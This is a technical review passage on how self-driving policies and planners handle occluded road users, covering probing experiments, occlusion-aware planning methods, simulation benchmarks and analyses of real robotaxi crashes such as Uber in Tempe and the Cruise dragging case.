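Probes of the imitation policy's network predicted the car's own future position much better than the future positions of other vehicles. On a score that combines precision and recall, they reached above 50% for the car itself but stayed below 10% for other vehicles. The network's activity predicted other vehicles' positions better than the raw input did, but with the most training data the advantage was about six percentage points one second ahead and less than two at four seconds.

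Before collisions, the probe's signal near the car stayed weak and diffuse in the imitation policy until the last second. If the policy had recognised the danger early, the signal should have risen well beforehand. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, though there were fewer collisions to analyse.

Jeon and colleagues conclude that the policies attend to the dangerous vehicle too late, but they analyzed only drives that ended in a collision. This excludes drives in which a policy predicted the danger and avoided it, so the delay may be typical of the policies' failures but not of their driving overall.

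In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained probes to score risk from the internal representations of agents, the ego vehicle and the map in three end-to-end policies: UniAD, VAD and DriveTransformer. With a two-second horizon, the probe on DriveTransformer gave a higher risk score to a frame before a failure than to an ordinary frame in about 83% of comparisons, against about 72% for a method that checked whether successive outputs were consistent. DriveTransformer's representations therefore contained a warning of failure, but the policy did not act on it well enough to prevent the failure. The probe measures overall risk, though, so it could respond to the ego vehicle drifting off the road even if the policy had not tracked any particular agent.

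### Changing a prediction to change the plan

To find out whether the networks use this information, Jeon and colleagues changed it and looked for an effect on the plan. They took the internal features of one surrounding vehicle, $g_o$, and shifted them towards a chosen future position:

$$g'_o = g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} w_l^s$$

Here $w_l^s$ is the direction that the probe associates with the vehicle being in square $l$ at future time $s$. The shift is averaged over the set of times $S$, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Nothing else was changed. The network then finished its calculation, and another probe on a later layer read out the car's own plan.

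In some scenes, the experiment moved the predicted vehicle to a position that the self-driving car should respond to, such as in the car's path. In others, it replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one to test whether the plan improved.

| Network | Past in its input | Plan responded to a moved vehicle | Plan improved after a correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 5 steps (0.5 s) | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
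| Reinforcement-learning policy | 1 step | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 11 steps (1.1 s) | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The plan changed as intended in just over 60% of cases for each network, so information about other vehicles affects planning at least some of the time. In the imitation policy, 20 of 23 attempts to make the car change its route succeeded, but only 4 of 15 attempts to make it speed up did.

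The probe reads out a plan, and Jeon and colleagues did not run the altered networks to see how the car would have driven. The change in the plan also may not always be specific to the new prediction. In most of their examples, moving a vehicle to a random position left the car's plan roughly as it was, but in one example it made the plan zigzag.

Jeon and colleagues did not analyse occluded vehicles separately, so none of this was a test of hidden agents. The reinforcement-learning policy receives only one time step, and the imitation policy's half-second of history would cover only a small part of the woman's time behind the van. But the method would also work on a policy with a longer memory. A tester could add the direction for "pedestrian behind the van" to the policy's activity on an empty street and check whether the car slows.

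Another of their experiments shows why such a test needs controls. They randomly removed surrounding vehicles from 10,000 scenes, which should have made driving easier. But when every other vehicle was removed, the policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals. The policies had come to depend on traffic, probably because the training recordings nearly always contained some. Similarly, a policy could drive differently after a pedestrian disappears even if it hasn't kept track of her.

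### Deleting a hidden road user

*Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test. Its policy, Alberti, learned to drive by reinforcement learning among copies of itself, using simple rendered images from four simulated cameras. The researchers deleted one nearby road user from a moment in a simulated drive, then measured the change in the policy's probability of braking and in its estimate of future reward. They did this 88,000 times in 16 scenes.

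The deletion had less effect when more of the road user was hidden, and none when the road user was completely hidden. A comparison policy that received everyone's exact position, hidden or not, continued to respond. Yin and colleagues also moved a pedestrian along a path behind a parked vehicle. Alberti's braking probability rose as the pedestrian came into view and fell back towards zero once the vehicle hid the pedestrian again.

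Alberti's design guarantees this result. It has no recurrent memory, and deleting a completely hidden person doesn't change its current input.

Yin and colleagues count the result as a strength because the policy does not rely on information that a real car would lack. That is right for a pedestrian who has never been in view, but a real car would have information about one who was in view two seconds ago, and a policy like Alberti discards it.

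Alberti drove cautiously where it could not see. In hundreds of simulated approaches to blind corners with a vehicle hidden behind them, it arrived more slowly than the comparison policy and was further from the hidden vehicle when that vehicle came into view. It was just as cautious at similar corners with nothing behind them, so it was anticipating possible hidden vehicles rather than keeping track of a particular one.

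An unchanged plan is also hard to interpret if the policy barely responds to people in plain view. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) compared six driving policies, including SimLingo, on nuScenes scenes with a visible pedestrian and on the same scenes with the pedestrian removed. At the recorded speed, the share of plans that would have hit the pedestrian differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between the two versions. With the pedestrian present, SimLingo's plan changed from a collision to a safe pass in 21 cases and from a safe pass to a collision in 30, a difference consistent with chance. Before testing whether a policy remembers a pedestrian hidden behind a van, a tester should therefore confirm that it reacts to her in the same place without the van.

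### How much history recent models receive

The driving models that the chipmaker NVIDIA has released take in only a fraction of a second of past video. NVIDIA lists four cameras and a history of 0.4 seconds for Alpamayo 1.5, or four frames at 10 frames per second. The much larger Alpamayo 2 Super came out in August 2026, and NVIDIA's *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026) lists images from several time steps and the car's own past motion among its inputs. A sample configuration for that model also uses four frames per camera. If those frames are also recorded at 10 per second, the last image of the woman would drop out of the input less than half a second after she went behind the van.

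These figures do not show what the policy running in a car on the road retains. According to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA introduces 32-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super model for level 4 robotaxi development*, the larger model is meant as a teacher for smaller models that run in the vehicle, and those may use a different input history.

The window is short partly because a longer one requires much more computation. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four cameras at 10 frames per second, where each image takes up 200 tokens, the units in which such a model processes its input. A 0.4-second history needs 3,200 tokens. A four-second history, just long enough to cover the woman's walk behind the van, needs 32,000 tokens and a hundred times as much computation for attention.

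Yan and colleagues, several of whom work at NVIDIA, had AD-Memo, a driving model with two billion parameters, write short notes about important road users and gave it those notes again as later input. The notes cover about ten seconds. They compared AD-Memo with a version that had the same training but no memory. Part of the test used all-way stops, where every driver stops and then leaves in order of arrival.

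| Test | Without memory | With written notes |
|---|---|---|
| All-way stops, average path error | 1.95 m | 1.87 m |
| All-way stops, success at moving off | 43.8% | 45.0% |
| All-way stops, questions about the scene | 35.3% | 51.7% |
| General driving, average path error | 1.88 m | 1.86 m |
| General driving, questions about the scene | 57.4% | 65.5% |

The notes helped the model answer questions far more than they helped it drive, partly because they were often inadequate. At an earlier stage of training, Yan and colleagues replaced the model's own notes for the all-way stops with reference notes. Accuracy on the questions rose from 46.0% to 89.5%, but success at moving off rose only from 40.7% to 44.7%.

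Yan and colleagues did not score hidden road users separately. Written notes would make that unusually easy, because a tester could check whether the notes mention a woman hidden behind a van, then delete that sentence and see whether the planned path changes.

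## Planning for road users who may be hidden

A car with too little memory to keep track of a hidden pedestrian can still slow beside a parked van in case someone is there. For years, engineers have built planners that take precautions like this.

### Stopping before the blind edge

The simplest rule is that a car should always be able to stop before the edge of the area it can't see into. If $d$ is the distance to that edge, $t_r$ the reaction time and $a$ the braking deceleration, the highest safe speed $v$ satisfies

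$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = -a\,t_r + \sqrt{a^2t_r^2 + 2ad}$$

With 10 metres to the edge, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car can stop in time from at most about 8.4 metres per second, or 30 km/h. A car travelling only slightly faster, at 10 metres per second, covers five metres before its brakes act and is still moving at 6.3 metres per second when it reaches the edge.

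The limit falls to 5.3 metres per second at five metres from the edge, 2.7 at two metres, and zero at the edge. A car that followed the rule strictly would stop at every parked van. Practical planners therefore calculate where a hidden agent could get to and how soon, so the car can keep moving if nobody could reach its path in time.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) describes a planner that accounts for hidden vehicles. Wherever a relevant lane disappears from view, the planner places a virtual vehicle with a range of possible positions, headings and speeds, up to 110% of the speed limit. It then computes the reachable set, which is every place such a vehicle could be at each future moment. The first bound on this set comes from limited acceleration. A vehicle that starts at position $s$ with velocity $\mathbf{v}$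 and can accelerate by at most $a_{\max}$ must be, after $t$ seconds, within a circle centred on $s + \mathbf{v}t$ with radius $\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}t^2$. With $a_{\max}$ set to 10 m/s², the radius is 5 metres after one second and 20 metres after two. The second bound comes from assuming that the vehicle follows its lane, and the planner uses the area where the two bounds overlap.

Every 0.1 seconds, the planner checks a path that starts with the next 0.1 seconds of intended driving and ends with an emergency manoeuvre. If the path stays clear of every reachable set, the car may follow the first part. If not, the planner tries a slower version, and if that also fails, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre the planner checked in the previous cycle.

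In a simulated T-junction, a container hid one arm of the main road until the car was about two metres from merging. When another vehicle was approaching, a planner that considered only visible vehicles drove towards the junction at nine metres per second and braked too late, while the planner with reachable sets stopped for the vehicle. When no vehicle was approaching, the planner with reachable sets slowed to about 2.4 metres per second before it could see far enough to merge.

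The guarantee covers only the agents in the model. Orzechowski and colleagues left out vehicles without right of way, vehicles driving far above the speed limit, and pedestrians, so their planner would not slow for the woman behind the van. Koschi and Althoff extended the approach to pedestrians and cyclists in 2020.

### What a worst-case planner can gain from memory

A planner that already assumes there is a person behind every van doesn't need to remember seeing someone go there, so memory can only help it rule out people who aren't there. In another of Orzechowski and colleagues' scenes, a passing vehicle blocked the car's view of a lane it had partly seen just before. The planner slowed more than necessary because it made the same assumptions about every edge of the car's view, regardless of what the car had just seen there.

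Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, measured how much such a memory helps. They listed possible positions and headings for hidden agents in eight recorded traffic scenes, then traced each one backwards in time. They discarded any that an agent could have reached only by crossing space the car had seen was empty.

Extending the history from one frame to 20, or about two seconds, ruled out 22% of the possible pedestrians and 18% of the possible vehicles. Pedestrians are easier to rule out because they move slowly and must have been nearby, while a vehicle could have come from further along a hidden road. Across the eight scenes, the total reduction ranged from 5% to 35%, depending on how much of the hidden area the car's movement had revealed.

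This memory of empty space allows a car to drive faster. Remembering a particular pedestrian instead helps the car identify where to be more careful than usual, which matters only if its planner treats some hidden agents as more likely than others.

### Planning with probabilities

Several planners choose actions using a belief state. Bouton and colleagues applied this to crosswalks and intersections with blocked views in 2018. They solved the problem for one road user at a time and combined the results, because the calculation grows quickly with the number of road users. Hubmann and colleagues' 2019 planner, as Tan and colleagues describe it, also accounts for what the car will be able to see later. Such a planner can make the car creep forward to get a better view, which a fixed speed rule would never do.

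Some of these planners represent the risk with "phantom" road users, virtual agents behind the obstacle, each with some probability of existing. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) argues that belief-state methods often need too much computing power for a car, and that worst-case planning is too cautious because a car that must exclude every possible collision may be unable to move until it has seen the whole hidden area.

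Their alternative limits the probability of a collision to a chosen value $\epsilon$. To estimate the probability $\Psi$ of staying safe, they simulate many drives from the car's current position and speed, with emergency braking whenever a pedestrian comes into view, and count the share without a collision. The controller then allows only actions that satisfy

$$A\Psi \;\ge\; -\eta\,\big(\Psi - (1-\epsilon)\big)$$

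where $A\Psi$ is the expected rate of change of $\Psi$, and $\eta$ is a constant between zero and one. While the car is safer than required, its safety may decline, but more slowly the closer it gets to the limit. If $\Psi$ drops below $1-\epsilon$, the controller has to raise it again.

In this formulation, when no pedestrian is in view, the controller's only information is the car's own state, so it would calculate the same risk whether or not a child had just run behind the van.

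### When a child has just gone behind the van

Suppose we accept a 0.001 chance of hitting someone at each van, and a person behind a van has a 0.02 chance of stepping out when the car is too close to stop. Both numbers are invented. If the car has seen nobody, the chance that someone is there is also 0.02, as in the earlier example, so the risk of hitting someone when passing above the stopping limit is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. This is below the accepted 0.001, so the car may exceed 8.4 metres per second.

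If a child went behind the van two seconds ago, and we use the probability of 0.9 from the woman's case, the risk is 0.018, which is 18 times the acceptable level. The car therefore has to stay within the stopping limit.

The car should also plan to stop more gently, because it is much more likely to have to stop. Orzechowski and colleagues suggest a similar adjustment: braking earlier where a conflict is likely and relying on a harsher emergency stop where it is not. The table compares emergency braking at 6 m/s² with gentler braking at 3 m/s² that leaves a one-metre gap before the blind edge. Both assume a reaction time of half a second.

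| Distance to the blind edge | Stopping limit, nobody seen | Stopping limit, child just seen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 12.8 m/s | 9.3 m/s |
| 10 m | 8.4 m/s | 6.0 m/s |
| 5 m | 5.3 m/s | 3.6 m/s |
| 2 m | 2.7 m/s | 1.4 m/s |

The lower limit should apply for as long as the child is probably still there. After four seconds with nobody in view, the probability of that in the earlier example was still 0.67, so the risk would be 0.013. If the child walks away in plain view, the car can go back to treating the van like any other.

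### Inference from other drivers

A car can also infer that someone is hidden from the behavior of a road user with a better view. If a driver in the next lane stops before a crossing for no visible reason, a pedestrian may be in front of that driver. Suppose a driver would slow in 80% of cases with a pedestrian there and in 5% without. Seeing the driver slow then raises the probability of a pedestrian from 0.02 to about 0.25.

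Afolabi and colleagues called this idea "people as sensors" in 2018. Itkina and colleagues later trained a network to use a driver's recent movements to map which areas ahead of the driver may be occupied, and combined the maps from several drivers. BiVO, a model by Christianos and colleagues, predicts where hidden agents are likely to be, then how they may move, so that an ordinary planner can use these predictions.

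The other driver's braking is evidence of someone who was never in view, as the beanbag was in the infant experiment. This method works only when another driver is reacting to the hidden person, and there may be no such driver beside a parked van on a quiet street.

ReasonNet, an end-to-end policy that Shao and colleagues published in 2023, has one component for relations between road users and another for information from earlier frames. Either component could improve driving around occlusions, so a higher score alone would not show that the policy keeps track of hidden agents.

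### Varying when a hidden agent appears

Wang and colleagues doubt that learned policies can handle hidden risks well. Two recent studies tested how learned planners behave when someone emerges from behind an obstacle.

*OnCue* (Ma, Song et al., 2026) inserts hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recorded traffic. It controls when each agent comes into view and when that agent would hit a reference car that doesn't react to it. The time between these two moments is the warning time. *OnCue* compares warning times of one, two and three seconds in the same street, with the same collision point, and lets each planner drive in closed loop.

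PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that simulates several possible paths and picks the one with the best score. LatentDriver is a learned planner, but it isn't fully end-to-end because it receives a list of nearby road users instead of raw sensor data.

| Hidden agent | PDM-Closed, 1 s warning | PDM-Closed, 3 s warning | LatentDriver, 1 s warning | LatentDriver, 3 s warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
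| Pedestrian | 66.7% | 18.2% | 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Cyclist | 59.1% | 5.5% | 66.0% | 82.1% |
| Vehicle | 92.1% | 0% | 76.2% | 93.7% |

The figures are the share of situations that ended in a collision with the agent. With longer warnings, PDM-Closed collided much less often, but LatentDriver collided more often. Ma and colleagues attribute part of LatentDriver's increase to its getting past before the agent arrived when warnings were shorter. In 29 cyclist situations, it avoided a collision with one second of warning but not with three. With one second of warning in these situations, it was typically about a second ahead of the reference car when the cyclist appeared. With three seconds, its median peak braking was zero.

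A planner can therefore avoid hitting a hidden cyclist without reacting to the cyclist. The comparison also changes the agent's speed along with the warning time, because an agent that appears later has to move faster to reach the same collision point.

### Revealing what is hidden

Ma and colleagues also ran each test with obstacles that still blocked the car's path but were transparent to the planner, so it received the positions of agents that would normally be hidden. Comparing the two versions shows how much a planner could gain from having the hidden agent's exact position.

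The next table covers tests in which, in a search of up to 1,316 manoeuvres, the reference car could avoid the collision only if it could see the agent before the agent emerged. Three of the planners are versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following traffic. One reacts only to what is visible, one drives at 30% of the usual target speed, and one adds virtual hazards near parked vehicles and crossing lanes. The last column gives the median distance each planner covered in four seconds in the pedestrian tests with the pedestrian removed.

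| Planner | Pedestrian hidden | Pedestrian revealed | Cyclist hidden | Cyclist revealed | Distance in 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to visible traffic | 100% | 7.2% | 100% | 26.8% | 40.9 m |
| Drives slowly everywhere | 11.6% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 14.4% | 23.9 m |
| Adds virtual hazards | 23.7% | 7.2% | 32.6% | 26.8% | 17.1 m |
| PDM-Closed | 83.8% | 53.5% | 87.9% | 61.8% | 41.1 m |
| LatentDriver | 73.9% | 73.9% | 79.2% | 79.2% | 45.6 m |

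When the planner that reacts to visible traffic received the positions of hidden pedestrians, its rate of collisions with them fell from 100% to 7.2%. On a real street, a perfect memory could supply some of this information, but only about people the car had already seen.

The same information did not improve LatentDriver's performance. Ma and colleagues suggest that the information may never have reached the network, because LatentDriver receives only road users within an area 80 metres long and 20 metres wide. If so, the network might still respond to a hidden cyclist included in its input, but the result shows that better information about hidden agents has no effect when the planner's input leaves them out.

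Virtual hazards greatly reduced collisions, but in the pedestrian and cyclist tests, driving slowly led to even fewer and the car covered more distance. Some of the slow planner's advantage comes from arriving after the danger has passed. With hidden vehicles, virtual hazards were a better compromise between safety and distance. The car collided in 16.0% of tests, compared with 11.1% when driving slowly, but covered 49.3 metres instead of 36.7.

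Some collisions under occlusion can be prevented without better anticipation. In 56 of a separate set of 515 tests, PDM-Closed collided when the agent was hidden but not when it was revealed. In 35 of these cases, the reference car still had a safe manoeuvre available after the agent came into view.

### Teaching a policy to slow beside parked vehicles

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested policies that drive from camera images. They rebuilt nuScenes streets as three-dimensional scenes, then inserted a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who walks out from behind it. They paired each scene with one that has the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian. A policy that has learned to stop beside every parked vehicle does well in the scene with the pedestrian but badly in the one without.

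The pedestrian comes into view between 1.1 and 2.0 seconds before the car would hit them at four metres per second. With a reaction time of half a second and a one-metre gap after stopping, the deceleration the car needs is

$$a = \frac{8}{4T-3}\ \text{m/s}^2$$

where $T$ is the warning time in seconds. This ranges from 5.7 m/s² for the shortest warnings to 1.6 m/s² for the longest, so the car can stop in time if it has already slowed to four metres per second.

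The policies learned from a rule-based demonstrator. In both scenes, it slows to this speed before reaching the parked vehicle, then brakes if a pedestrian appears. After each round of training, Luo and colleagues generated more scenes at the warning times where the policy had failed most. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive are vision-language-action models, and LAW is an end-to-end planner built around a world model.

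| Policy | Plans without a collision | Slowed before the parked vehicle | Braked when the pedestrian appeared | Progress with no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, before training | 0.261 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.751 |
| AutoVLA, after five rounds | 0.579 | 0.575 | 0.115 | 0.914 |
| ReCogDrive, before training | 0.390 | 0.297 | 0.045 | 0.884 |
| ReCogDrive, after five rounds | 0.765 | 0.631 | 0.185 | 0.733 |
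| LAW, before training | 0.967 | 1.000 | 0.035 | 0.113 |
| LAW, after five rounds | 0.791 | 0.872 | 0.550 | 0.872 |

The first column gives the share of planned paths without a collision, checked at several moments around when the pedestrian appeared. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive improved mainly by slowing before they reached the parked vehicle, but they still rarely planned a noticeably shorter path once the pedestrian appeared.

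The braking measure may be unfair to ReCogDrive because it uses the first frame in which any of three cameras shows the pedestrian, while ReCogDrive receives only the front camera. But AutoVLA receives all three and scored even lower, so the missing cameras can't fully explain the low scores.

Before training, LAW scored 0.967 because it stayed safe by hardly moving. In the paired scenes, it made only 11% of the demonstrator's progress even when there was no pedestrian.

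The paired scenes also kept ReCogDrive from learning to brake indiscriminately. When Luo and colleagues removed them but kept the amount of training the same, the share of plans without a collision rose from 0.751 to 0.944. However, progress with no pedestrian present fell from 0.669 to 0.224, and braking in response to the pedestrian fell from 0.165 to 0.035. The policy that braked indiscriminately would have looked much better if judged by collisions alone.

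### From plans to driving

The collision-free shares come from open-loop tests, and AutoVLA's improvement did not carry over when its own actions moved the car. In 163 simulated closed-loop scenes, its collision rate rose from 36% before training to 75% after the five rounds, then fell to 12% after two further rounds of closed-loop training. ReCogDrive's collision rate fell from 44% to 10% after the five rounds and to 5% after the closed-loop training.

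Luo and colleagues also ran ReCogDrive on a full-size van and pulled a dummy out from behind a parked vehicle. The original policy passed safely in one of five trials, the version after open-loop training in four, and the version after closed-loop training in two. Five trials each are too few to rank the versions reliably.

The four successes came largely from the car moving more slowly when the dummy appeared, at 2.87 metres per second compared with 3.98 for the original policy. But in the trials without a dummy, the same version's median minimum speed was 3.91 metres per second. If the two kinds of trial had looked alike until the dummy appeared, the car should have slowed about as much in both. The difference could be chance, or the cameras could have picked up some sign of the dummy or the equipment that moved it.

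### A habit near parked vehicles

In the simulated scenes, the pedestrian is hidden from the start, so the two scenes in a pair give identical images until the pedestrian emerges. A policy that slows before then can only be responding to the parked vehicle and the street. The demonstrator slows to four metres per second even when nobody is there, so it teaches policies to slow in this way, and the measure of unnecessary braking doesn't penalise them for it.

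Ma and colleagues' hidden agents also stay out of view until the chosen moment, so neither study tests whether a policy remembers a particular person. ReCogDrive could hardly remember one, since it receives one current image and the car's own recent positions. AutoVLA receives images from the last 1.5 seconds, less than half the time the woman takes to walk past the van.

A habit of slowing beside parked vehicles also depends on recognising the type of obstacle, while remembering a person would not. Luo and colleagues inserted only parked vehicles as obstacles in training and testing, so it is unclear whether the policies would slow for someone hidden by a moving bus or a hedge.

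### What caution costs without memory

In principle, a car that can always stop before every blind edge can be safe enough without keeping track of whether anyone is there. But driving this cautiously is slow, and the planners that Ma and colleagues tested still had many collisions despite making much less progress.

The earlier limits give a rough idea of how much time memory could save. Suppose a car drives 20 metres past each van at either 8.4 or 6.0 metres per second. The lower speed takes about one second longer. If the car has seen a child go behind one van in fifty, a policy with memory needs the lower speed only at that van. A policy without memory must either slow down for all fifty, which adds about three-quarters of a minute, or use the higher speed everywhere and rely on hard braking when the child runs out.

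Training a learned planner to be careful had similar drawbacks. Ma and colleagues trained LatentDriver on a mix of ordinary driving and safe manoeuvres from their tests. In tests where the reference car could still avoid the hidden agent after it appeared, LatentDriver's collision rate was 23.7%, compared with 78.4% after the same amount of training on ordinary driving alone. With the hidden agent removed, the distance LatentDriver covered in eight seconds fell from 71.1 to 58.4 metres, and the share of tests in which it was at fault for hitting another road user rose from 0.4% to 4.6%.

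Much of the benefit came from lower speed. Slowing the ordinary version until it covered the same distance achieved 57% of the reduction in collisions. The remaining 43% suggests that the planner had also learned when to slow down or steer away.

Extra braking can also cause the car to be hit from behind. In 148 naturally occurring encounters, the car came into contact with the other road user in 23.4% of cases with the trained planner, compared with 3.4% with the ordinary version. Most of these contacts were with following vehicles that replayed their recorded paths and could not brake. When Ma and colleagues let the followers brake almost immediately, the figure fell to 4.1%. When the followers saw the scene one second late, it was 6.1%.

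Memory can't replace this caution either, because many people step out without having been seen earlier. A policy such as BeyondSight, which keeps track of agents after they are hidden, would have no earlier sightings to use in either study's tests.

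## Crashes and near misses involving agents out of view

Official reports on real crashes sometimes record, to a tenth of a second, what a car's sensors detected and where its software placed each road user. In some crashes, the software lost track of an agent it had already detected. In others, the agent came into view too late for the car to stop, or stayed in view while the software predicted its path incorrectly. The last column of the table is a judgement, not an official finding.

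| Case | The agent | Would better memory have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Visible but misread | Probably |
| Cruise, left turn, 2022 | Visible but misread | No |
| Cruise, dragged pedestrian, October 2023 | Detected, then lost | Probably, by preventing the dragging |
| Zoox, fallen scooter rider, 2025 | Detected, then lost | Yes, but the injuries came from the earlier impact |
| Waymo, cat, 2025 | Hidden under the car | Yes, if the car had detected the cat earlier |
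| Cruise, city bus, March 2023 | Front half detected, then hidden | No, but better correction would have |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, 2026 | Apparently hidden until the last moment | Probably not |

### A discarded history in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software recorded as the car approached her at about 45 mph (20 metres per second).

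| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
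| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Nothing hid the woman during this time, but the software never predicted that she would cross the road. Whenever it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Without them, it usually predicted that she would stay still. Once it had kept the same classification for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the lane like a vehicle.

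If the software had kept her earlier positions, it would have had a 1.7-second record of her movement by the time she was 3.9 seconds from impact. She would have moved 2.4 metres sideways in that time at 1.4 metres per second, which doesn't fit an object travelling along a lane. The car was still 74 metres away and could have stopped before reaching her by braking at a steady 2.7 m/s².

The software did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was then about 22 metres away and would have needed about 27 metres to stop, even if it had immediately braked as hard as the software allowed. Uber had designed the software to avoid reacting to false alarms by suppressing braking for a second, and it did so here. The person supervising the car was looking down until about a second before the crash.

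Keeping the history alone might not have been enough. The software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. The company said the revised software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). But Uber had made many other changes by then, so this does not show how much keeping the history contributed.

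In 2022, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was turning left as another car approached at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's recall filing, the software predicted that the car would turn right into the taxi's path, so the taxi braked. The other car then left its lane, went straight on and hit the taxi. Memory would not have helped, because the taxi had the other car in view but was wrong about what the other driver would do.

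### The pedestrian dragged in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her, stopped, then drove on with her underneath. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the taxi's data, and Cruise (2024) released a redacted version of the analysis in a filing to a California regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in that analysis into one.

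| Time from taxi's impact | On the street | In the taxi's software |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | She enters the crosswalk | Tracks her as a pedestrian |
| −4.7 s | She stops in the next lane, blocked by traffic | Still tracks her |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her | Still tracks her |
| −2.0 s | The Nissan carries her along | Loses her, then detects her intermittently |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane | Does not brake |
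| −0.25 s | The taxi is almost upon her | Detects occupied space, orders braking and steering |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph | Places her beside the taxi and records a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops on top of her | Starts a manoeuvre to pull over |
| 1.83 s | The taxi moves off, dragging her | Has no track of her |
| 5.8 s | The dragging continues | Detects abnormal wheel movement and orders a stop |
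| 8.8 s | The taxi stops after about six metres | Still has no track of her |

Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her completely if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. A human driver would have needed more time to react. Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the taxi needed to start braking.

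Koopman argues that there were several warning signs before the pedestrian landed in front of the taxi. The software had tracked her as she stopped in a traffic lane, and the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would cross the taxi's path, not whether they would hit each other. Avoiding the taxi's first impact with her therefore depended mainly on predicting what might happen to her while she was in plain view, though continuous tracking might have let the taxi brake sooner.

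The dragging is more clearly a failure to keep track of her. At the moment of impact, the taxi's own body hid most of her from the lidar sensors used to track objects, leaving only a raised leg in view. The software used the latest tracking information to decide which side of the taxi had been hit, but that information did not match her actual position, so it recorded a side impact. It then tried to pull over, whereas after a frontal impact it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

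The software needed an up-to-date estimate of where she was. It did not need to remember that she was a person, because its collision response treated every small or unknown object as a possible person. The simulated players that always went to where a reward was last seen made a similar mistake about location.

A map error also contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre should have ended, but the map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time the taxi dragged her, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them.

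Better tracking would therefore probably have prevented the dragging, but a rule that needs much less memory might have too. Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed a remote operator's permission to move, because it had just lost track of someone who had probably been hit. Instead, it moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, before any operator could assess the scene. Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles in November 2023, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023).

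### Beside and under a stopped car

On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a driverless Zoox taxi that had stopped before a right turn, and fell to the ground next to it. The taxi then completed the turn without touching the rider again. A copy of the federal crash report, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, lists the rider's injuries as a chipped tooth and jaw pain.

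Zoox recalled the software in all 270 of its vehicles. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a vehicle that was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second could set off "without continuing to detect" someone lying in certain places right beside it. The filing doesn't specify whether the sensors could not detect the person there or the software discarded what they detected.

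Either way, remembering that someone had just fallen there should have kept the taxi still, but it would not have prevented the rider's injuries, which came from the first impact. Zoox's update was meant to improve tracking and to stop the vehicle from moving when someone is close to it, according to a company statement quoted in Heise's *Amazon subsidiary Zoox*.

In October 2025, a Waymo taxi that had stopped to pick up passengers in San Francisco killed a cat called KitKat. Mission Local (2025) reports that security footage showed the cat had been under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds, although Waymo first said it "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". Two witnesses said the cat had sat in front of the car for five to eight seconds before going under it. A woman crouched by the tyre to coax it out, and the car drove off soon after she stepped back.

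Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that a human driver would probably have seen the cat go under the car and understood that it was still there. Cummings said Waymo's cars lack "object permanence" and forget whatever goes underneath them because autonomous vehicles "don't have a memory". Cummings also said Waymo had not paid enough attention to the Cruise dragging.

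The footage fits this explanation but can't confirm it. Waymo has not released the car's own recordings, so it isn't known whether the software detected the cat before it went under the car. If the software didn't, it had no earlier detection to remember. The claim that autonomous vehicles have no memory is also too broad, because a Cruise taxi that crashed into a bus in 2023 was still relying on a part of the bus it could no longer detect.

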